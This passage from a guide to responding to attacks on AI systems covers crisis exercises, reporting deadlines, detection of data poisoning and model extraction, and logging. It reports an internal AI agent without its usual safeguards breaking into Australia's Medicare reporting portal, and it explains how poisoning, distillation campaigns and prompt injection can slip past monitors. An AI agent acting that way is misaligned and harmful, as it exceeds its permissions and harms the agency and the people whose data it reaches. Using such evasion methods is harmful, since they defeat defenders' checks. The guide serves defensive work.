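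Once the objectives are set, the unit has to keep people informed without overwhelming them. ANSSI suggests a short, frequently updated summary for decision-makers that covers the schedule, delays and risks. The repair teams need reviews several times a week, and the business departments about once a week. The rest of the staff should hear what will change for them, but usually not the details of the remediation. Someone should also log every action, since containment measures often cause failures of their own, and courts and insurers may later ask for the record.

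ANSSI advises leaving crisis mode as early as possible, usually before remediation is complete. The bank could dissolve its unit in week 12, when it has a trustworthy model in service, and leave the third objective to ordinary management. But the rest of the bank may then lose interest, and somebody may reconnect customer feedback without the checks because fraud losses are rising again.

### What the crisis exercises found

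Most evidence about how crisis units handle AI incidents comes from tabletop exercises, in which participants discuss a fictional attack without touching real systems. ANSSI held one at Campus Cyber on February 11, 2025, with about 200 professionals of 20 nationalities and 50 facilitators and observers. About 70 companies took part, from large technology firms to start-ups.

The organisers spread the professions evenly across several crisis rooms. Two facilitators ran each room, one a specialist in crisis management and the other in AI security. They revealed the scenario in stages and asked set questions at each stage, eleven in all, on subjects such as the first actions to take, the choice of suppliers and the risk to important customers.

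In the first part of the scenario, opportunistic attackers exploited a critical vulnerability in an open-source model for office work, and an AI office assistant leaked data. In the second, a state attacker compromised a critical AI control system at an airport by poisoning its video surveillance data. The two parts are well paired because a company can usually do without the assistant for a while, but an airport needs another way to watch its terminals before it disconnects anything.

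The participants largely agreed on immediate action. ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices*, a written summary of their answers, puts isolating the affected system first. Most favoured cutting its internet access but leaving the power on to preserve evidence. An investigation should start at the same time, with AI security experts, log analysts and possibly data scientists. For critical systems, the participants also saw merit in a controlled downgrade, in which the organisation reduces what the AI does while keeping essential operations running.

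The summary is less consistent about crisis management as a whole. Its answer to the seventh question first calls for a significant overhaul of existing strategies and treats adaptation as only a starting point. Later, the same answer says that these strategies do not need rethinking in depth, and that organisations should add AI's particular problems to their existing arrangements. It describes AI as a real paradigm shift for cybersecurity, but advises spokespeople not to present it as a "game changer". The conclusion favours adding AI to existing plans.

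The contradiction probably comes from merging the views of different groups. The summary doesn't attribute either position to anyone or show how many people held it, so it can't settle whether AI needs its own response process. The disagreement hardly affects who should be in the unit, because both positions lead to a team with mixed expertise. The reason given in the summary is that someone has to determine whether the organisation is facing an attack or a malfunction, and the two are harder to tell apart with AI.

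CISA's exercises in the United States dealt more with cooperation between organisations. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes the June 2024 exercise, a four-hour simulation with more than 50 experts at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia. Participants included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, the FBI and the National Security Agency, according to Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024). They worked on what information companies and government should share during an attack on an AI-enabled system. In FedScoop's *CISA leads its first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*, a CISA official explained that one aim was a common vocabulary.

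At the time, CISA planned to test its playbook after releasing it. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the second exercise instead tested a draft, and this time the participants included operators of critical infrastructure who were introducing AI. Testing a draft was better because CISA could still change the text. CISA credits about 150 specialists from the two exercises with shaping the final playbook. It is unclear whether the discussions also led to the playbook's broader definition of an AI incident.

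These exercises are good evidence of which questions people can't answer and which colleagues they need to ask, but weak evidence of how well a crisis unit would perform. ANSSI's participants came from different companies and had no authority over one another, so no group resembled a real crisis unit with its own budget and rivalries. The exercises produced a set of recommendations, which ANSSI presents as a synthesis that does not commit the participants or organisers. A discussion cannot show that a unit following those recommendations recovers faster.

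A tabletop exercise at the bank could reveal that the model owner and the head of card payments each believe the other has the power to switch off the fraud model. It would miss technical problems, such as fixed rules that are too slow for a million payments a day, or a version 4 that needs a software library the servers no longer have. CoSAI recommends other tests besides quarterly tabletops. Technical drills test containment and recovery and measure response times. In full-team exercises, staff test communication channels and practise notifying regulators, while simulated attacks show whether anyone notices them. ANSSI has published its scenario, questions and facilitators' notes in English, so a company can begin with a discussion at little cost and then run drills to test the answers that people were confident about.

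### Model provider, cloud host and customer

The bank can make its own decisions because it built the model. An organisation that rents a model shares the response with at least one other company, and often with a cloud host too.

CoSAI divides the work between providers and consumers. Providers include the developers of base models and agents as well as the companies that host the APIs. They are responsible for the model's robustness, its built-in safeguards and the security of the servers that run it. Consumers are application developers and the organisations that use the applications. They manage the prompts and the material the model receives, filter inputs and outputs in their own applications, monitor compliance and detect incidents.

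Customers are poorly placed to detect incidents because they see only their own prompts and answers. The provider sees requests from thousands of customers, and only the provider knows whether somebody has altered the weights. If a model began to behave strangely for everyone, each customer would see a handful of odd answers and might well blame its own prompts. A contract should therefore require the provider to warn customers and give them a contact who answers at night.

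Putting the host among the providers also makes it easy to miss that a company may rent a model from one firm and run it on another firm's servers. The host can then isolate a server or preserve network logs without knowing anything about the model. The developer can explain a strange answer but can't see who logged in to the server. CoSAI wants contracts to define the incident duties of cloud services, model providers and suppliers of the software that connects them. For the bank, which trains its own model on rented servers, the most useful clause would require the host to keep logs for longer than the 42 days the fraudsters went unnoticed.

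The customer depends most on the provider for repairs. With ordinary software, the supplier issues a patch and the customer installs it. Participants in ANSSI's exercise said this often fails with models, because an update may disrupt customers' fine-tuning. They discussed adding stronger filters around the unchanged model, temporarily replacing it with a corrected one, and making small changes to the weights with instructions for customers. All of these require the customer to know which model it is using and how it has modified that model.

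An organisation that uses an open-source model may have no provider to call, as in ANSSI's office-assistant scenario. Its own engineers are then responsible for following security alerts, understanding the model's dependencies and applying corrections quickly. Access to the code makes their investigation easier, but participants thought it might also help attackers exploit vulnerabilities faster. More generally, ANSSI's report gives suppliers a duty to protect their customers and customers a duty to check what they are buying.

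If a supplier is compromised, the customer needs a way to continue without it. Participants in the exercise recommended mapping all supplier dependencies, putting security clauses in contracts, conducting regular audits, and planning how to bypass or temporarily replace each important supplier. The supplier contact in the crisis unit should keep a paper copy of the map, since the incident may affect the system that stores it.

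### Late notice: Australia's Medicare portal

The breach of the Medicare portal shows how badly two organisations can communicate even when both have security teams. Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service run by Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

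OpenAI took almost eight weeks to discover the breach, which its security team had documented by August 12 after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. The company then took about four more weeks to tell Services Australia, and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It was reasonable to check the facts, but OpenAI could have warned the agency before it finished. A two-line notice in August would have let the agency save its logs and look for the weakness while OpenAI kept investigating.

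The notice arrived at 2.42 a.m. on September 10 in a mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later during a daily check. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the minister responsible conceded that the agency checked the mailbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted that the company's protocols were not good enough.

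The wording may have caused further delay. The email was about a "security vulnerability", although it also said that a model had already used the weakness to read internal files and create a test file on the server. Services Australia handled it as a report of a possible vulnerability. Its staff began validation after the weekend, on Monday, September 14, and confirmed the weakness the next day. The agency informed the Australian Cyber Security Centre on September 15, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email.

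Most of the remedies are simple. The organisation that sends a notice should state in the first line that an intrusion has occurred, telephone the recipient, and ask for confirmation that somebody has read the message. The recipient should immediately treat a report of actual access from an identifiable company as a suspected incident, whatever the subject line. The two sides also need to agree on when to go public. Information Age reported that Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

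A tabletop exercise would probably have missed the problem with the mailbox, because the participants would have agreed that the security team receives the notice and moved on. An unannounced test email at three in the morning would have exposed the problem within a day and a half.

### Notification deadlines

The unit's duties to outsiders include reporting as well as telling victims. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, defines reporting as a formal notice to an authority within a set period. The slides warn against treating a duty to report as a substitute for the ability to respond, and against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. The worry about deadlines is fair, though the slides also present the work of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers whose members have to meet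 such deadlines.

EU law partly addresses the concern by requiring reports in stages. Under NIS2, the directive on the security of important services, an organisation sends a brief early warning, then a fuller notification and later a final report. DORA, the regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms, has a similar reporting process, which banks follow instead of NIS2's.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | What starts the clock |
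|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organisations that control personal data | 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Becoming aware of a personal data breach |
| NIS2 | Essential and important entities | 24 hours for the early warning, 72 hours for the notification; final report one month after that | Becoming aware of a significant incident |
| DORA | Banks and other financial firms | 4 hours for the first report, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware | Classifying the incident as major |
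| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days at most; 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Becoming aware of a serious incident |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovering a critical safety incident |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Learning of a critical safety incident |

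In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the AI Act's high-risk rules, so a provider should confirm which date applies to its system. US organisations that don't develop AI have other duties. CoSAI points out that all 50 states have their own breach notification laws and that health and finance also have federal rules, so it recommends taking legal advice.

Nearly all of these time limits start when somebody knows about the incident. A 72-hour limit that began when OpenAI's team documented the Medicare breach would have expired on August 15, 26 days before the email. It would not have shortened the eight weeks in which nobody at OpenAI had noticed the breach. The reports in the table go to authorities, so a company could meet every deadline without telling the victim.

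If the bank is in the EU, the laws written for AI are irrelevant. The bank doesn't develop frontier models, and the AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The urgent deadline comes from DORA, a financial regulation, and runs from when the bank classifies the poisoning as a major incident. The GDPR may not apply if the fraudsters falsified only records of their own payments. If the SOC finds that they also took over other customers' accounts, the bank has 72 hours from that discovery to report the breach, so the lawyer in the crisis unit needs to see the investigators' findings on the day they make them.

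## Detecting attacks through the pipeline and the API

The bank took 42 days to learn of its incident, although there was evidence much earlier in both the pipeline and the API. False confirmations were entering the training data, where pipeline checks might have caught them. The payments behind those confirmations had also passed through the API, because the bank scores every payment. Other attacks leave traces in only one of these places. An intruder can swap a model file without sending the model any requests, and a customer who copies a model by querying it never touches the pipeline.

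### What hashes, signatures and provenance records prove

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different string. With a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that produces the same string. The ML team records a model's hash when it approves the model, and each server computes the hash again before loading the file. If the two strings match, the file is the one the team approved.

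A matching hash doesn't prove that the model was sound when it was approved. It also proves little if an intruder can edit the list of hashes, because they can then replace both the file and its recorded hash. Digital signatures solve this second problem. The pipeline uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature, and the server checks it with a matching public key, which can't create signatures. A valid signature proves that somebody with the secret key signed exactly this file. But anyone who steals the key, or gets into the pipeline before the signing step, can still produce a file that passes.

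Training data needs a slightly different arrangement because the feedback store grows every day, and a hash of the whole store would be out of date by the next morning. The bank can instead close each day's feedback as a batch that includes the previous day's hash. Someone who later edits a reply from week 3 would have to rewrite every batch since then to hide the change. This chain of hashes does not protect against new false replies, which become part of the next batch.

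A provenance record lists where a file came from and what produced it. At the bank, the pipeline would build one in four steps:

1. When a day's feedback closes, the pipeline records the batch's hash, the account behind each reply and the form through which it arrived.
2. When training starts, it records the hashes of all the batches used, the version of the training code, the third-party packages and the settings.
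3. When training ends, it adds the hash of the new weights and the test results, and signs the whole record.
4. Before a server loads the model, it checks the signature and confirms that every input has a record of its own.

If a rogue employee wrote false replies directly into the database, the first step would expose them because those replies would have no matching form submissions. The fraudsters' replies do have matching submissions, since real account holders sent them through the proper form. Versions 5 to 10 would pass all of these checks because the bank's own pipeline built and signed them from data that nobody had altered after it arrived.

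The records still help against the fraudsters because they link each reply to an account. The bank can sort feedback by account age. Once it suspects an account, it can list every model version trained on that account's feedback. CoSAI recommends tracking which user inputs enter the training data and what effect they have.

When one of these checks fails, the server should refuse to load the file, and the alert should go straight to the SOC for immediate attention. The innocent explanations, such as a damaged download or an engineer who skipped the signing step, are few and usually quick to rule out.

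### Labels, training metrics and error rates

Poisoning that passes the file checks may still change the statistics. The simplest statistic to watch is the label rate, which at the bank is the share of flagged payments that customers confirm as genuine. Suppose the bank normally receives 20,000 replies a week, 80 per cent of them confirmations, and the fraudsters add 200 false confirmations. The overall rate rises from 80 to 80.2 per cent, well within ordinary weekly variation.

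The false confirmations are easier to detect if the team looks only at accounts less than 60 days old. Suppose these accounts normally send 300 replies a week, of which 80 per cent are also confirmations. With the 200 false confirmations added, 440 of 500 replies are confirmations, or 88 per cent. Chance alone would typically move the rate in a group of that size by about 2 points, so a jump of 8 points is worth a phone call. The team could have seen the jump in week 5 if it was already sorting replies by account age.

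Training metrics, mainly the loss, can also help detect poisoning. The loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels, so it starts unusually high when a new batch contradicts what the model has already learned. A cluster of high-loss replies from similar accounts suggests poisoning, although a real change in customers' habits also raises the loss.

Test results can be misleading because teams often test a model on part of the new data. If that data contains false feedback, a poisoned model scores well by agreeing with it. The bank needs a second test set, labelled by its own fraud analysts, that customers can't influence. The team should run each new version and its predecessor on this set and look at the payments on which they disagree. Finding a backdoor usually requires scanning the model itself, which is part of the clean-up.

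The most reliable signal is the error rate measured against confirmed fraud, but it comes late, because cardholders may take weeks to report a payment they didn't make. In the meantime, poisoning can make the model look better, because as it learns to let the fraudsters' kind of payment through, it flags fewer payments and fewer customers complain about blocked cards. At the bank, enough claims on payments with low scores don't come in until the end of week 10. An analyst then looks at the feedback on similar payments and finds confirmations that can't be true.

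Participants in ANSSI's crisis exercise recommended monitoring models' performance in production for drift or unexpected bias that might indicate manipulation. They also recommended monitoring data flows, the data each model can access and the history of its results. This advice is sound, but a team that monitors only averages can follow all of it and still miss a small, targeted attack.

### The population stability index

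Many teams track changes in a model's scores with the population stability index. The team divides the scores into bins and compares the current share in each bin, p, with the share in a reference period, q. The index is the sum of (p − q) · ln(p/q) over all bins. It is zero if the shares are unchanged and grows as the two distributions become more different. A common rule of thumb is to raise an alarm at 0.1.

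Suppose 50 per cent of the bank's scores in the reference period were low, 30 per cent medium and 20 per cent high, and this week's shares are 40, 30 and 30 per cent.

| Score | Reference share q | Current share p | p − q | ln(p/q) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

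The sum is about 0.063, so there is no alarm, even though the number of high scores has risen by half. At a million requests a day, the top bin receives 100,000 more payments each day.

Targeted poisoning changes the index far less. If 500 fraudulent payments a day score low when they should score high, the shares change from 50/30/20 to 50.05/30/19.95 per cent and the index is about 0.000002. For small changes, each term is close to (p − q)²/q, so a shift one tenth the size makes the index about one hundredth as large. The fraudsters could move 100,000 payments a day from the high bin to the low one and still stay below the alarm threshold.

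Computing the index for narrower groups helps. Suppose the 500 payments belong to a type that customers make only 4,000 times a day, with the same 50/30/20 split beforehand. The shares for that type become 62.5/30/7.5 per cent, and the index is 0.15, which raises the alarm. But the team doesn't know which type the fraudsters will choose, so it has to watch many at once. Very small groups also produce alarms by chance. With only 20 payments a day in three bins, the index would pass 0.1 on roughly one day in three even without an attack.

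The index also depends on the reference period. If the shares moved from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30 in five equal weekly steps, a team comparing each week with the previous one would never see an index above 0.003. Participants in ANSSI's exercise favoured monitoring systems that adapt to new data. These raise fewer false alarms when customers' habits change, but a patient attacker can gradually train them to accept malicious traffic as normal, as the fraudsters did with the bank's model. The bank should keep a fixed reference, such as a month of data its analysts have checked, alongside the adaptive one.

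### What to record at the API

Every request to a model should leave a record that connects the caller, the input and the result. The list below has the fields that matter most for detection, taken from CoSAI's longer list of what to log.

| Field | What it contains | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The user, program or agent that sent the request | A stolen key, or many accounts acting together |
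| Prompt or other input | The text or data sent to the model | Hidden instructions, or the same template sent many times |
| Retrieved documents | Files or pages the system fetched to help with an answer | A poisoned document, or one the user had no right to see |
| Tool calls | Each tool an agent used, with its arguments | An agent reading, sending or deleting things outside its task |
| Output | The model's answer or score | Leaked secrets or personal data |
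| Model version | The exact model that answered | An unapproved or replaced model |

CoSAI also asks for the time, the response time, the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes) and a session identifier that links related records. The identifier is easy to neglect but very useful. The log of the mail assistant that leaked files, for example, contains an incoming message, a file search and an outgoing message, each ordinary for a mail assistant. An analyst can see that a stranger's message led to the search only by reading these records in order, under one session.

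Ordinary security monitoring would probably have missed this. The network records show an encrypted connection to the usual mail server, the endpoint records (from the assistant's own machine) the usual program running, and the login records a valid credential with the right permissions. According to ExecutiveGov, participants at NIST's May workshop warned that these three kinds of monitoring may not capture prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised actions by agents. Microsoft makes a similar point on its security blog and lists signals that many organisations don't yet collect, including unusual patterns in outputs, sudden increases in user reports and odd behaviour after an update. Without these signals, defenders may first hear of an incident from customers or social media.

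Some of the missing evidence is in the text that a model writes while working out what to do. A speaker from Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, argued in an abstract published by NIST (2026) that detection signals for agents move into this "reasoning layer". Workshop participants made recording it a technical priority. This may be difficult for companies that use another company's model. Anthropic, for example, encrypts the reasoning of its Claude models and gives customers a summary, because competitors want the full text as training data. The customer's SOC then has to rely mostly on tool calls. These are firmer evidence because they record what the agent did, while its written reasoning may not accurately explain why.

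According to *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2026), customers who call the incident response team at Amazon Web Services often lack basic records: logs of prompts and answers, the history of model versions, records of who read the training data and traces of agents' decisions. Saul recommends a reference card that starts from a business function and lists the questions an investigator would ask, the log that holds each answer and the query to run.

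The bank's API is easier to monitor than most because it has only one legitimate caller, the payment software. Any request from another source is grounds for an alert. Attacks that come through the payment software are harder to detect, because it passes on payments from a million customers, some of whom are fraudsters.

### How copying a model shows up in the traffic

Model extraction leaves a pattern because attackers need wide coverage of the skills they want to copy. Their requests tend to be numerous, repetitive in form and concentrated on a few valuable subjects. AI companies usually call model extraction a distillation attack, although distillation is also a normal way for a company to make a smaller version of its own model.

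The best-documented cases come from Anthropic. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed three campaigns to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, although Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. The campaigns involved over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Lawfare mentions an attack on Google's Gemini that involved 100,000 queries.

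Anthropic detected the campaigns from patterns across many requests rather than from any single one. Its example is a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which any customer might send. The prompt was suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic switched to it within 24 hours.

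By September, the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers seven Chinese companies and gives request counts for five of them. The last column shows requests per account per day where Anthropic published both the number of accounts and the number of days.

| Company | Exchanges attributed | Period in 2026 | Accounts | Requests per account per day |
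|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | More than 3,500 at the peak | About 850 at the peak |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day stretch | Fewer than 6 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not given | Unknown |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day stretch | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 | About 13 |

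The figures for Moonshot and Zhipu cover only part of each campaign. Moonshot's network relayed almost 300,000 requests in its ten days, and 770,609 of Zhipu's exchanges passed through one step of its extraction process in ten days.

A limit on requests per account would have slowed Alibaba and Zhipu, but Moonshot's accounts sent fewer requests than many ordinary users do. Moonshot's prompts were also hard to recognise. According to Anthropic, the company forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude, presented Claude's answers as coming from its own model, Kimi, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Because real people had written the questions, they were as varied as any others. Alibaba, by contrast, added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning, and repeated text like this is very easy to search for.

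Moonshot was easier to detect when it tried to recover Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude's answers contained a reference that let Anthropic's API look up the full reasoning later in the conversation. Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. DeepSeek used the same method. An ordinary customer has little reason to carry a reference into a new session, so this rare sequence of operations was the most useful signal, and it depends much less on how many requests each account sends.

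Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts before acting, because banning accounts one at a time achieves little. When it closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Some accounts in that pool were also passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic is accusing competitors, and it has campaigned for the export controls that these findings support, so its attributions deserve more caution than its descriptions of the traffic. The descriptions are also the part other providers can use.

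A provider can see only its own part of a campaign. MeriTalk reported that US security agencies had warned that the companies spread their activity across model providers, cloud platforms and services that resell access to several models. The agencies recommended better detection of unusual prompts, accounts and networks, and more information sharing between providers. They also suggested that providers subtly alter their answers when they suspect malicious distillation, to make the answers less valuable. An honest customer suspected by mistake may then act on a subtly worse answer without knowing it, whereas a wrongly banned customer would know about the mistake and could complain.

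### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose that 50 of the bank's million daily requests come from payments that fraudsters make to plant false feedback. A detector that catches 99 per cent of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of honest ones would raise about 50 true alerts a day and about 5,000 false ones, so only about 1 per cent of the alerts would be real. If an analyst needs five minutes for each alert, a day's alerts would take about 420 hours, or more than 50 eight-hour shifts.

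The table shows what happens when the bank changes one thing at a time.

| Arrangement | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 50 | 5,000 | 1% |
| Catches every malicious request | 50 | 5,000 | 1% |
| False-alarm rate cut to 0.1% | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Second, independent signal must agree | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| Second signal must agree, but often makes the same mistakes | 45 | 1,000 | 4% |
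| Only accounts under 60 days old | 40 | 100 | 28% |

Catching more attacks makes almost no difference, since the detector already catches nearly all of them. Analysts' time depends on the false alarms.

Combining signals helps if they fail for different reasons. In the fourth row, the second signal catches 90 per cent of attacks and also flags 2 per cent of the first detector's false alarms. One detector might look at the payment and the other at whether the account shares a phone number with other accounts. In the fifth row, the second signal flags 20 per cent of the false alarms, perhaps because both detectors flag unusual amounts, and most of the benefit disappears. A vendor's claim to combine a dozen signals therefore means little unless the buyer knows how often those signals are wrong about the same customers.

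The last row assumes that new accounts send 20,000 requests a day, including 40 of the 50 malicious ones. Narrowing the scope to these accounts cuts the false alerts to about 100 but misses the other ten malicious requests. That may be acceptable at the bank, where the aim is to discover the campaign, because finding 40 malicious payments is enough to start an investigation. It would be unacceptable if a single missed request could cause serious harm.

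The bank can also count alerts per account. Suppose a million honest customers make seven payments a week each, and 35 fraudulent accounts make ten each. If an analyst reviews only accounts with at least three alerts in a week, all 35 fraudulent accounts should be reviewed, along with only about four honest ones. The estimate of four assumes that false alarms fall on customers at random. In practice, customers with unusual habits set off the detector repeatedly, so more honest accounts would be reviewed. The fraudsters can also stay below the threshold by making one payment from each of 350 accounts, much as Moonshot's network kept its requests per account low.

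These percentages depend on how common attacks are, so they change once the bank knows it is under attack. If 5,000 of the day's million requests were malicious, the original detector would raise about 4,950 true alerts and 4,975 false ones, so about half of all alerts would be real. This is the best reason to follow the recommendation from ANSSI's exercise that monitoring systems adjust their sensitivity after a confirmed attack. A threshold that would produce more alerts than the SOC could handle in an ordinary week may be reasonable for a few days in week 11.

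### How well detectors work

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) reports an early result from a large live system, where the company estimated that new safeguards had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that the false-positive rate was below 0.1 per cent and that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of Claude's reasoning.

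Anthropic used other defences alongside the detector. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company restricted the movement of reasoning data between accounts, used a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, and penalised persistent abusers with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. A two-stage design generally suits rare attacks because a quick first check can clear most traffic and leave the rest for a slower, more careful one.

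The result is good news for providers, but it doesn't show how much the classifier contributed, because several measures worked together. It also isn't from a controlled test, in which the tester plants the attacks and so knows how many there are. The counts come from live traffic, so both the before and after figures omit any campaign that nobody noticed. If the false-positive rate applies to single requests, a rate of 0.1 per cent means up to 1,000 false alarms for every million honest requests. That is tolerable for a block that a customer can appeal, but far too many for analysts to examine by hand.

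Attackers also run tests. In one case in Anthropic's September report, an unnamed company sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority, but some worked, and the company used those in a larger attack. A filter that stopped 99.9 per cent of 12,000 techniques would still let 12 through, and an attacker needs only one. Many filters fail against attackers who can study them and adapt. The provider should therefore treat rejected attempts as evidence, since 12,000 different attempts to reach the same hidden text are a conspicuous pattern even if they all fail.

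An organisation can run a controlled test of a detector on its own system before relying on it. For poisoning, the bank could copy its clean data, add 200 false confirmations a week and retrain a model that never goes into service. A colleague who knows how the monitors work should choose the false confirmations. The team then records which alarms go off and how many weeks each takes, and repeats the test with 50 and 400 false confirmations a week. It also runs the test with none to count false alarms.

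Testing a prompt injection detector requires both attacks and ordinary messages. The ordinary messages should include difficult cases, such as a security newsletter that quotes an injected instruction as a warning. Testers should also get several attempts to rewrite attacks that the detector caught, because a fixed list of old attacks mainly measures whether those attacks were used to build the detector.

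Teams tend to underestimate how many ordinary messages they need to test a detector. If it raises no false alarms on 1,000 of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, which would mean 3,000 false alarms a day on a million messages. To show with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 0.01 per cent, the team needs to run the detector on about 30,000 ordinary messages before deployment without a single false alarm.

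### From ML monitoring to the SOC

An alert about model behaviour usually goes to the ML team, and the SOC may never hear of it. CoSAI recommends connecting AI monitoring to the SIEM (security information and event management) system, where a SOC collects records from many sources and looks for links between them. Sending it every change in a model's scores would add to the false alarms, so someone has to sort the changes first.

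At the bank, an alert could pass through four steps:

1. The monitoring system opens a ticket with the model version, the dates, the statistic and its normal range, and the accounts or payment types involved. It also stops automatic deletions.
2. The ML engineer on call checks for ordinary causes within four hours, such as a public holiday, a new card product or a change in the data format.
3. If none of these explains the alert, the engineer sends the ticket to the SIEM with a sentence on what the change would allow an attacker to do.
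4. A SOC analyst compares the accounts with records the ML team can't see, such as shared devices, addresses and login times, and both teams agree on a provisional label.

The sentence in the third step takes a minute to write and is the part people are most likely to leave out. "Confirmation rate for new accounts 88 per cent, normal range 76 to 84" means little to a security analyst, who needs a sentence such as "Someone may be teaching the fraud model to ignore a type of payment" to know what to look for.

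Alerts about a failed signature, an unknown caller at the API or a tool call that sends data to an unknown recipient should go straight to the SOC, because waiting for an engineer to find a statistical explanation would delay the response. The SOC should also alert the ML team to suspicious activity that could affect training. If it finds a hundred accounts opened from one device, the ML team should know before the next retraining, even if no one has used the accounts to steal anything yet.

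The analyst's decision should also go back to the ML team, so that the engineers learn which alerts were real and can adjust their thresholds. Language models can help sort the alerts, but an attacker can hide instructions to them in the prompts they examine. CoSAI advises putting strong security controls on any monitoring that uses language models.

### The privacy cost of logging

Complete logs help detect attacks, but they are also a valuable target for thieves because people put medical questions, passwords and company secrets into prompts. Microsoft points out that AI systems often have strong privacy defaults, with little logging, short retention and anonymised inputs, which reduce the evidence available after an incident. It recommends deciding how to balance privacy and evidence before an incident, because the decision doesn't get easier during one.

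Anthropic's September report shows how much such logs can contain. Anthropic examined the traffic that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relayed and found surveillance footage of a single person in Chengdu, working credentials for a Russian government database and the internal plans of a Chinese technology company. Requests from Xiaomi's users contained names, contact details and company data belonging to hundreds of people. Many of these people had never chosen to use Claude and had no way of knowing that Anthropic held their data.

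Covert monitoring can also damage a provider's reputation when it is discovered. *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, reports that in March Anthropic quietly began looking for signs such as Chinese time zones and links to Chinese AI companies. The company withdrew the mechanism after a researcher discovered it. The base-rate problem also makes such signals especially unfair, since almost no one with a Chinese time zone is distilling a model.

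An organisation can reduce the conflict by keeping different kinds of record for different lengths of time. Identity, time, model version, token counts and tool names reveal much about extraction and coordinated accounts, and are less sensitive than the text. The organisation can keep these for months and delete the full prompts sooner, unless an alert has flagged the session. It can also store a fingerprint of each prompt, computed so that similar prompts have similar fingerprints, and search for repeated templates after deleting the text. Prompt injection is harder to handle this way because a fingerprint doesn't reveal what a hidden instruction told the assistant to do. Systems that read outside messages therefore need to keep the text for longer, with fewer people allowed to open it.

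How long an organisation should keep logs depends on how slowly it discovers attacks. Saul advises checking that log retention covers the average time to detection, beginning with the most important systems. The average is too short, because when an attack takes longer than that to find, its early logs will already have been deleted. The bank should keep its feedback records for the longest time an attack could plausibly go undetected.

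Privacy law doesn't forbid this, but the GDPR allows an organisation to keep personal data only for as long as a stated purpose requires. "Security" is too vague a purpose to justify keeping everything. The bank could instead state in writing that it keeps the link between feedback and accounts for 180 days to detect and trace poisoning, and specify who may consult the link and when it deletes the data. The bank's task is easier than a chatbot operator's, because the bank already has to keep payment records for other reasons and needs to add only a few fields to make them useful for detection.

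## Investigating the cause and preserving evidence

At the end of week 10, the bank's earliest fraud claims on low-scoring payments are for payments made in week 7. Version 6 is also poisoned, even though it is the last version before the trouble seems to start and therefore the obvious one to restore. If the bank restored it, it would spend days testing and installing it, and would then go on missing the same frauds.

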